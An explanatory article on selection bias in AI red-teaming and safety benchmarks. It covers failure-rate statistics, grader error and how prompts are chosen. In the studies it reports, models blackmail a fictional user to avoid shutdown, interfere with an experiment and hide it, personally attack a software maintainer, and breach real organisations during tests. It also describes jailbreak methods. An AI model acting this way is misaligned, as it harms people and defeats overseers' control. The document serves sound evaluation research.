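# Selection bias in red-team prompts and AI benchmark scenarios drawn from vivid cases

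## What a failure rate measures

Selection bias in AI safety testing is the gap between how often a model fails on the prompts (the text or conversations it replies to) that its testers chose and how often it fails on the inputs they want to make a claim about. Testers seldom pick prompts at random. They pick cases that somebody remembers as vivid or severe, or cases on which an earlier model failed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual pre-release test as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that testers selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for finding faults, but a failure rate of, for example, 12% on them does not mean that 12% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

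### Red-teaming, benchmarks and graders

In red-teaming, people, or other models acting for them, try to make a system do what its developer forbids. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings, showing that a weakness existed and how to reach it. One success is enough to show this, however typical or unusual the prompt.

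A failure rate is the share of tested prompts, responses or runs in which the model does what the test counts as wrong. Red teams now often report one as well, called the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so testers can run many models on the same items. Some items are plain questions. Others are scenarios, in which testers place the model in an invented situation and record what it does. Williams and colleagues' tests include coding tasks that are impossible to complete, meant to show whether a model will cheat to pass the check.

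Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so most use an automated grader, a program that marks each reply as a failure or a pass. The grader may be a simple search for telltale words or another language model with written instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the public AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating can lead evaluators to favour what a machine scores easily over what they set out to measure.

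The counting rule matters as much as the grader. An earlier study sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 0.31 from one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled fifty replies to each of the same requests at a high randomness setting, counted a request as successful if any reply was, and got 0.83. Their grader was not identical to the earlier one, but the rule alone is bound to raise the rate, because a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in fifty tries about 40% of the time. A rate per response and a rate per request over fifty tries are different quantities, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

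A failure rate also depends on the prompts. In some categories of that 160-request set, models complied more than 80% of the time with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "Political Activities", they judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. The high rates in such categories were due in good part to the choice of requests, and editing the list could have cut them sharply without any change to the model.

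A failure rate describes a model together with a set of prompts, a counting rule and a grader. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the stricter claim that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol changes the number while the model stays the same.

### Two mixes of inputs

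Suppose the model, the counting rule and the grader stay fixed, each prompt gets one reply, and only the prompts vary. The target distribution, P, is the mix of inputs that a claim is about, such as next month's ordinary use. The test distribution, Q, is the mix in the prompt set. P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of input x in each mix, and the shares in each mix add up to one. If the claim is about determined attackers, P is the mix of requests those attackers send, and a prompt set that badly misrepresents ordinary use may represent that mix quite well.

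Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x. It is a chance, not a yes or no, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. The failure rate under each mix is the average of f, with each input counted according to its share:

F(P) = Σ P(x) f(x)  and  F(Q) = Σ Q(x) f(x)

The importance ratio, r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), measures how much selection changes the share of each kind of request x. If a kind of request makes up one conversation in a thousand but six prompts in ten, its ratio is 600. A kind that the testers neglected has a ratio below one. The average of r over the target distribution is always one, because Σ P(x) r(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1.

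The link between the two rates takes one further line. Because Q(x) = P(x) r(x), the test rate F(Q) equals Σ P(x) r(x) f(x), which is the average under P of the product of r and f. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Here the product of the averages is 1 × F(P), and therefore

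F(Q) = F(P) + Cov(r, f), with the covariance taken under P.

The covariance term is the selection bias. The formula requires only that every prompt in the test set could occur in the target mix. A contrived scenario that no user would type has P(x) = 0, so its ratio is undefined, and any failure on it adds to F(Q) but not to F(P).

Survey statisticians have the same result. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that when a survey records only some members of a population, the error of the sample average equals the covariance between being in the sample and the answer, divided by the fraction of the population in the sample. This is the formula above, where the ratio is N/n for the n people in the sample and zero for everyone else in the population of N. Meng stresses that the equality is algebraic and holds however the sample came about.

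Picking prompts unevenly biases the test rate only when the testers' preferences are correlated with the chance of failure. If testers favour long prompts, but long prompts fail as often as short ones, the covariance is zero and the test rate is right. The rate is too high if testers favour prompts that are more likely to fail, and too low if they favour prompts that are more likely to pass. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018), a survey-sampling paper, likewise identifies the correlation between inclusion and outcome as the critical term in the bias.

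Vivid prompts could push the failure rate in either direction. Many are in the set because a model failed on them, which raises the rate. But developers have had strong reason to train against notorious requests, so a new model may handle them better than requests nobody wrote about. Which effect is larger depends on the set. A separate section covers how prompts get into sets.

The bias also differs from one behaviour to the next, since each has its own f. A set that gives an accurate failure rate for fabricated citations can give a very inaccurate one for self-harm content. Meng makes the general point that data quality depends on the purpose, so the same dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another.

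### A worked example

A hypothetical chat service receives three types of request. Type A is everyday use, type B touches on sensitive subjects, and type C pushes the model to do something it should refuse. A tester looking for faults builds a prompt set mostly from types B and C.

| Type of request | Share of traffic (P) | Chance of failure | Share of test set (Q) | Ratio Q/P | Failures per million conversations | Failures per 1,000 test prompts |
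|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday | 98% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.10 | 98 | 0.01 |
| B, sensitive | 1.9% | 1% | 30% | 15.8 | 190 | 3 |
| C, pressing | 0.1% | 20% | 60% | 600 | 200 | 120 |
| All | 100% | | 100% | | 488 | 123 |

The true rate in traffic is 488 per million, or 0.049%. The test rate is 12.3%, about 250 times as high. The model, the grader and the model's chance of failing on any given request are the same in both columns. The covariance accounts for the whole difference of about 12.25 percentage points, and almost all of that comes from type C, which has both the largest ratio and the highest chance of failure. If the tester had used only everyday requests, the test rate would have been 0.01%, about a fifth of the true rate.

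The test set also distorts how failures are distributed across types. Type C produces 98% of the failures in the test but 41% of those in traffic. A developer who eliminated every type C failure would see the test rate fall from 12.3% to 0.3% and could reasonably report a forty-fold improvement, while users would see about two fifths fewer failures.

The factor of 250 is specific to this model, so testers can't use it to convert another model's test rate into a rate in traffic. A successor might fail on 10% of type C requests instead of 20%, but on 0.05% of everyday requests instead of 0.01%. Its test rate would be 6.3%, half the old one, but its rate in traffic would be 0.078%, which is 60% higher than before. The factor between the two would then be about 80. A tester who knew the traffic shares and the failure rate for each type could calculate the true rate by reweighting, but the traffic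 shares are often unavailable.

A test with no failures is no safer to generalize from. Kaur calculates that if a model gets through 520 prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This does not bound the failure rate in deployment unless something links P to Q, because the failures may occur on prompts that are rare in the test set but common among users. The covariance is exact, but a tester cannot compute it from the test set alone.

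### Sampling noise and grader error

Sampling noise comes from which prompts and replies a finite test happens to contain, and it shrinks as the test grows. With 1,000 prompts from the tester's mix above, a 95% interval runs from roughly 10.3% to 14.3%. With 100,000 it narrows to between 12.1% and 12.5%, still far above 0.049%. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that more items and tighter intervals reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution but not the error from generalizing beyond it. Some of the intervals in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, also cover the wider universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark, but those questions still belong to Q. In Meng's example, the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and reporting a vote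 for Donald Trump made some 2.3 million responses about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Grader error is a wrong mark on a reply, and it would remain even if the prompts were a perfect sample of P. Meng's identity and the one above both assume that the recorded values are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is the true rate times the share of real failures the grader catches, plus the share of replies that are sound times the fraction of those it wrongly flags. In their illustration, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because on one system the grader's mistakes are mostly missed failures and on the other they are mostly false alarms. Grader error distorts the rate most when failures are rare. If a grader catches nine failures in ten and wrongly flags one sound reply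 in a thousand, the measured rate on the example's test set would be 11.2% instead of 12.3%, a small difference. On a random sample of the traffic, it would be about 0.14%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the counted failures would be false alarms.

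## Deciding which question the rate should answer

Before choosing prompts, a tester has to decide which claim the failure rate should support. Five claims are common: the model can fail in a certain way, it fails that way at a certain rate in ordinary use, it gives in to a determined attacker at a certain rate, it is safer than another model, or its worst possible failure has a certain severity. A prompt set that suits one of these claims can be useless for another.

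### Five claims and the prompts they need

To show that a model can do something, testers may pick the most vivid prompt they can think of and rewrite it until the model fails, because one confirmed failure is enough. A high failure rate on that prompt means others can easily reproduce the failure, and a rate of zero means only that this much searching found no failure. The tester does need to describe what the prompt asked for, because a failure the prompt requested is evidence of a different thing from one it did not. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, separates capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model that lies when instructed to has shown the capability, but only lying without an instruction is evidence of the propensity.

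Testing a claim about ordinary use requires prompts from ordinary use, drawn at random or with known probabilities that the tester can later adjust for. Vivid cases can't support such a claim unless the tester corrects for their over-representation. On a proper sample, a higher rate means that users will run into the failure more often, but a rare failure may still be severe. Random samples are also poor at finding rare failures. Ten thousand random conversations from the hypothetical chat service in the worked example would contain about ten type C requests, which push the model to do what it should refuse, and the model would fail on about two of them.

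To measure how often a determined attacker succeeds, the tester has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, including the number of attempts, and then attack within those limits. A fixed list of old attacks is a weak substitute, because a real attacker who is refused tries something else. A high rate shows that attackers with those resources will usually succeed, while a low rate shows only that the methods tested usually failed within those limits. Someone with a new method or a hundred times as many attempts may do better.

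To find out which of two models is safer, a tester needs prompts that represent the use or attack in question and that weren't chosen by looking at one model's failures. The tester then runs both models on these prompts and counts failures by the same rule. A large gap suggests that the model with the lower failure rate is safer for that use. A small gap may mean that the models are similar, or that the prompts are so easy or so hard that both models fail on almost none or almost all of them.

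Vivid prompts are also appropriate when the question is how bad the worst case is. The tester searches for the most harmful thing the model will do and reports it along with the effort it took to find. The worst outcome found is a lower bound on the worst case, since more searching may find something worse. A high rate on the resulting prompt shows that the model reliably behaves that badly in that situation, but a low rate is not very reassuring if a single failure would be a disaster.

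The answers to two of these questions can differ widely for similar models. *PropensityBench* (2025) is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a model can choose a harmful tool. Under standard tests, OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 2.2% and its o4-mini 7.8%, but pressure drove the rates of models with such low scores as high as 59.3%. The 59.3% figure is relevant to the worst case. None of the three figures estimates prevalence, because the scenarios are not a sample of what users do.

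### The blackmail study and its critics

The best-known dispute over these distinctions concerns *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study with Aengus Lynch as lead author. The researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails and let them act on what they read. The emails showed that the user planned to deactivate the model and was having an affair. In one run Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to send others "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities" unless he called off the shutdown. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the user in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

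The researchers had tuned the scenario to produce the harmful act. In Transformer's 2025 news article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch says that if a model responded by emailing the chief executive, the team wrote into the scenario that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept closing off options until the harmful act looked like the best one left. He denies that this amounts to telling the model to commit the act, because the model could always accept being replaced.

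In the notation of the previous section, this test distribution Q puts nearly all its weight on a single input x. The 96% is therefore a fairly precise estimate of f(x), the chance of failure on that input. It carries no information about P(x), the share of real use that looks like this, which may be close to zero. According to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Press coverage mostly left this out. One headline, quoted in Transformer, was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and the result came up in Congress.

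Summerfield and colleagues object that contrived scenarios of this kind reveal little about a model's propensity or about the prevalence of such behaviour in the real world, because nobody knows whether a less contrived scenario would produce it. They draw a comparison with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when researchers celebrated striking cases, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without counting how often apes produced meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything a chimpanzee called Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

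Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing controls. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver between them, and researchers then report an attempt to avoid shutdown. They point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way. Without the dessert version, a tester cannot tell whether the frightening subject matter affects the result.

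The researchers reply that they were running a stress test. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on the study, wrote that the team had made clear in all its discussion of the study that the scenario did not represent normal usage. Developers train models never to do such things, so a single case, however odd the situation, shows that the training has not fully worked. Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated this defence. They accept that anecdotes can flag worst cases, but say that a tester must also show that the behaviour recurs, since one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. The blackmail study partly meets this requirement, because the models misbehaved in run after run. But repeating one scenario many times does not show what the models would do in a different one.

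I think the reply successfully defends the claim that models can do this, and that Summerfield and colleagues' objection holds against anyone who quotes 96% as the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail. The study's purpose made that misreading likely, because the scenario was selected for salience. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, that the point of the exercise was to be able to describe the risk to policymakers with results "visceral enough to land with people."

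### What later work changed

The same British institute then tried to run the experiment its researchers had asked for, and had the same difficulty as Anthropic. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) set out to measure when models act against their users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Their first versions typically produced no cases, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. They consider such tuning acceptable for showing that a safeguard fails, but not for explaining why it fails.

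Their reason is a problem they call circular analysis. Suppose a tester starts with a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps editing until the model misbehaves. The tester then deletes the threat, and misbehaviour drops. This drop doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. The tester kept this version of the scenario because it happened to produce failures with the threat in place, so almost any change to it would probably lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by trying each edit on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models.

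Järviniemi and colleagues then gave up on absolute rates and measured how much each feature of a scenario changed the odds of misbehaviour. On this measure, going from 1% to 2% counts about the same as going from 33% to 50%. They varied twelve features independently across 23 models and 11 environments, including whether the model had a goal that conflicted with the humans' goal and whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and collected 628,653 samples. Where giving the model a goal, or one that conflicted with the humans', had a sizeable effect, it raised misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour would work had only a small effect, which they take as some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the consequences. These results concern what makes misbehaviour more likely, and they say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings, since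 they had still optimised the scenarios to produce failures.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for serious failures, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent has to run an experiment it objects to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

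Lynch and colleagues call the result "not a broad model ranking". They developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version that would trigger the behavior. Sampling noise is also large. By their interval method, 11 hidden cases in 20 runs is compatible with a rate between 34% and 74%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. They treat these numbers more cautiously than most readers treated those of 2025, though they found cases by the same method.

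Once a test becomes notorious, developers may train their models on the problem it measures, as Anthropic did with blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 post from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic scenarios of the same general kind. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A tester who took the blackmail rate as a general measure of good conduct would have overrated Sonnet 4.5. This is the downward bias from vivid prompts that the previous section described as possible.

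### Incidents without denominators

Some failures have occurred outside invented scenarios. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. When a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected its proposed code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These cases can't be dismissed as artefacts of a fictional email account, and they are strong evidence that test agents can reach real systems and do harm there.

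An incident count does not give a rate without the number of runs in which the same thing could have happened and somebody would have noticed. Three breaches could mean a rate of one in a thousand if there were 3,000 such runs, or one in ten million if there were 30 million. The count is also a minimum, since some incidents go undetected or unreported, and dramatic ones are more likely to come to light.

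Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. If incidents triple in a year while agent runs grow tenfold, the rate per run has fallen by 70%, though newspaper readers will probably have the opposite impression. The share of agents involved in a single incident can't replace the rate either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. Those agents were exchanging messages, so the episode is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. They were also all taking a cyber test, so even a complete count of runs would be a poor guide to agents that do office work.

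### When attack success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is valid if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. To check this, a tester writes down what counts as success, the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, and how many tries count towards each goal. The second is measurement validity, which means each measured rate must accurately estimate its quantity.

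One published comparison, between Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, does not meet the first condition. Generation Exploitation samples many replies under varied settings, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient appends a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, the first method scored 89% and the second 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient drew only one. The request from the previous section that succeeds once in a hundred tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. A more even comparison would try 392 of the 500 strings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient generates as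 it runs.

Allowing many tries can also make elaborate attacks look more effective than they are. The fifty-reply test described earlier reached 0.83 with no attack. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study reached 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The graders differed, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but anyone proposing a new attack under a many-tries rule should show that it beats simple repetition.

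The second condition may not hold when graders make different errors on the models or attacks being compared. In one study, graders often marked the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they seldom made with other models. Attacks that append nonsense text may also produce rambling replies that graders mistake for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method, since a single overall figure can hide these differences. The requests must also actually be harmful, which many of the 160 discussed earlier were not.

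Using the same prompts for both models does not remove selection bias from the comparison, although it often reduces it. Write f_A and f_B for the two models' chances of failure on an input, and apply the formula from the previous section to each. Subtracting gives

F_A(Q) − F_B(Q) = F_A(P) − F_B(P) + Cov(r, f_A − f_B).

The measured gap between the two models is right if the over-represented prompts separate them no better than the other prompts do. In the worked example they separated them much better, so the successor model looked safer on the test but was less safe in traffic. Prompts that a tester developed against one of the two models are a particularly bad choice because they over-represent the cases where that model fails.

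### From a score to real-world risk

Even a valid benchmark rate doesn't measure how often the situation arises or how much harm follows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a proportion an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because "probability" encourages readers to generalise.

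Their first correction multiplies the failure rate in each category by that category's prevalence in real conversations. They illustrate it with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, taking prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below gives the products, recomputed from their figures.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
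|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The printed results for the last two categories, about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, do not follow from the printed prevalences. They do follow if the two prevalences are swapped, so one column probably contains an error. Either way, failure rates that differ by a factor of nine lead to exposures that differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

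The multiplication corrects the mix of categories but not the selection bias within each one. Benchmark authors wrote the self-harm prompts, and real users in distress may phrase things quite differently. The multiplication also counts every non-refusal as a failure, although a user who mentions self-harm may need an answer.

Yu and colleagues then estimate the yearly damages a platform could expect from copyright litigation. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They multiply this rate by the share of queries that look like jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, and they estimate two to three orders of magnitude more for a large platform or for severe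 damages. They present it as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The 1% includes jailbreak attempts of every kind, not just copyright requests, and a tenfold error in any term makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

How much people use a model can matter more than its failure rate. In one test of how models respond to American teenagers' mental-health questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, chiefly because its platform had an estimated 59% share of use, compared with 3% for Anthropic's. A parent choosing between the two models would want the rates, but a regulator deciding where to look first would want the burden.

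If testers chose a benchmark's prompts because models fail on them, its failure rate may be far above the rate in ordinary use, by a factor of 250 in the worked example. Yu and colleagues propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges, but when the rate is already too high, a margin moves the estimate further from the truth. Treating the rate as a lower bound makes sense when the concern is failures the benchmark leaves out, since no benchmark includes every way of failing, or attackers who will try harder than the testers did.

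## Finding out how the prompts were chosen

A paper that reports a failure rate usually describes where its prompts came from, and that description often shows which way the rate is biased. Researchers take prompts from their own imagination, news and incident reports, user complaints, and tests that an earlier model failed. They also shape the set when they revise scenarios, decide how many prompts to include for each type of harm, and leave in near-duplicates. Many sets combine several of these sources and choices, and the biases can add up or partly cancel.

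### Availability

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to remember, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), a review of whether language models share such habits, describes how the heuristic leads people to overestimate how likely rare but memorable events are.

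Availability could affect both how a failure rate is measured and how readers interpret it. A person writing fifty prompts that might cause trouble will probably start with cases they remember, so memorable cases get a large share of the test distribution Q. A reader who can easily picture the resulting failures may then overestimate how often they happen in use. Tversky and Kahneman's work applies directly to the reader's mistake, but extending it to the writer is an extrapolation, because choosing test material is a different task from estimating a frequency.

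No published experiment appears to have tested whether availability affects which prompts AI red-teamers write. The nearest study, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), describes three experiments in which 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days inside a simulated company network. To trigger availability, the researchers planted folders of files with memorable names and no strategic value, and recorded whether the attackers wasted time on them. Only the second experiment left out these folders, so that the researchers could compare behaviour with and without them.

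A positive result there would show that memorable names distract skilled attackers. It would be weak evidence about which harms a prompt writer thinks of. Twenty people per experiment is also a small sample for separating one bias from the four others that the traps targeted. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) calls research on attackers' biases a young field. For now, the argument that availability shapes prompt sets relies on its plausibility and on what the sets contain.

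### Imagination and reuse

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how practitioners build red-teaming datasets by interviewing 22 people who design or evaluate them. Some wrote prompts from scratch, some adapted existing sets, and some drew on people's interactions with models. In their review of earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that match regulations, or that feature in high-profile public controversies. The availability heuristic would predict the focus on controversies, but this observation comes from their reading of the literature, and they did not count prompts.

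AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, belongs to this group because its makers devised the requests instead of collecting them from users. Such a set can overstate or understate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Severe requests are usually more likely to produce a failure than everyday ones, so a set full of them overstates the rate. But authors also leave out requests they don't think of, and so miss any failures those requests would cause. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teamers usually picture the threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, and so neglect harm that happens without one. They cite research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A red-teamer picturing an attacker has no reason to write an ordinary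 message in that dialect. In the notation used earlier, Q/P is zero for such messages, and a test set without them understates how often the model fails in this way.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a concern among researchers that red teams lacking diversity miss some kinds of harm. It also cites a finding that people rated the same conversation as more harmful when they belonged to the group it stereotyped. Who writes and marks the prompts can therefore affect both the kinds of harm covered and the number of prompts marked harmful.

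A benchmark that reuses prompts from an earlier set inherits the choices made in selecting them. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) notes that several other safety benchmarks were built from AdvBench and HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests mentioned earlier. Good scores on three sets with a shared source are weaker evidence than good scores on three separately built sets, because anything the source omitted is probably missing from all three.

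### News and incident reports

Reporters start from something that went wrong and choose the cases that will interest readers. Suppose that 1% of a system's failures are dramatic and the press covers half of them, while the other 99% are dull and the press covers one in a thousand. Dramatic cases then make up about 83% of the coverage. A tester who builds prompts from that coverage will fill most of the test set with dramatic cases, even though they are only 1% of the failures.

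Prompts drawn from reported failures will overstate the failure rate of the system in the reports, or a similar one, because they describe situations in which it has already failed. They may understate the rate for a later version if the developer has since trained against those failures, as Anthropic did with blackmail.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) built the safety prompts in *SSP-Bench* from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI. They had a language model write harmful requests based on the documented incidents. Five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, responded safely to fewer than 70% of these prompts, although each had scored at least 93% on a collection of older safety tests. Across the fourteen models they list for both, the average failure rate works out at about 18% on the new prompts and 5% on the older tests.

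That difference cannot all be attributed to the incident reports, because other steps also affected which prompts were chosen. While generating prompts, the program proposed new topics based on the categories that three small models had found hard. Another group of models then answered every candidate, and the program assembled the final set using a score that rewarded difficulty, disagreement between models, variety and distance from the old prompts. Disagreement had the largest weight, and it is greatest when half the models fail on a prompt. The score therefore favoured prompts with a failure rate near 50% in that group, whatever the rate among requests based on real incidents. The old score was also an average of nine tests, two of which checked replies for harmful language rather than whether the model refused.

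Deniz and colleagues wanted a set of prompts that would tell models apart, and this kind of selection makes sense for that. The models they ranked also played no part in choosing the prompts. But the 18% is an average over prompts that a program chose partly because they were hard, so it does not estimate how often real incidents would recur.

### Complaints and flagged conversations

Developers of deployed models can also collect conversations in which a user complained or an automated filter flagged a problem. These prompts come from real use, so their wording isn't contrived. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for instance, are production prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. But developers choose these conversations because something seemed to go wrong in them, so the failure rate in the set will normally be far higher than the rate across all conversations.

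The mix of failures in complaints also differs from the mix in conversations. Someone who asked for forbidden help and got it has little reason to report the model, and someone who believed an invented citation doesn't know there is anything to report. Suppose rude replies and invented citations each occur in 100 conversations per million, and users report one rude reply in twenty but one invented citation in two thousand. The complaints will contain a hundred times as many rude replies as invented citations, and a developer who relied on them would conclude that invented citations were hardly a problem.

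Automated flags depend more on what the filter can detect than on what users notice. A filter for violent language will flag violent conversations, including many harmless ones about films or history, and miss a politely worded scam. If the developer uses a similar filter to grade the new model's replies, both steps will miss the same failures, and the test will look more reliable than it is.

### Filtering on failure

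Some authors explicitly select prompts by running candidates through a model and keeping those it fails on. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For each question, a trainer reviewed four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if none was wrong. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the finished set wrongly.

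The effect of a filter like this is simple to calculate. Let p be a model's chance of failing on a given prompt, and suppose a tester runs every candidate prompt once and keeps the ones that fail. A prompt enters the set with probability p. If the tester runs it again, it fails again with probability p, so the chance that it enters the set and then fails a second time is p². Over all candidates, a share E[p] enters the set and a share E[p²] enters it and fails again, where E stands for the average. The failure rate of the kept set on a rerun is therefore

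E[p²] / E[p].

In a pool where 1% of prompts have a failure probability p of 0.5 and the other 99% have p = 0.001, the average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If a tester runs each prompt once and keeps those that fail, the kept prompts fail E[p²]/E[p] of the time when run again. E[p²] is about 0.0025, so that rate is about 42%, or 70 times the pool's rate for the same model.

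Keeping only failures makes each prompt's ratio r equal to p/E[p], so by the covariance formula from the first section, the bias, Cov(r, p), equals the variance of p divided by its average. The bias therefore depends on how much p varies between prompts. If every prompt in the pool has p = 0.02, the variance is zero and filtering doesn't raise the failure rate. A test of 10,000 such prompts would produce about 200 failures, but only about four of those (2%) would fail again on a rerun, because the 200 are no harder than the rest of the pool.

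Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group picked for an extreme result tends to be less extreme the next time because luck contributed to the first result. This can make a useless fix look effective. If a developer collects failures, makes an ineffective change to the model, and reruns the same prompts, the failure rate will fall from 100% to 42% in the first pool and from 100% to 2% in the second. Running the unchanged model again on the kept prompts gives the proper baseline.

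The details of the filter matter too. If a prompt has to fail twice in two runs to be kept, the first pool's rerun rate rises to 50%, since almost everything with p = 0.001 drops out. If one failure in four tries is enough, as in SimpleQA, the rerun rate falls to about 35%, because four tries let in more prompts that failed by bad luck. (SimpleQA's four answers came from different models, so the calculation applies only roughly.)

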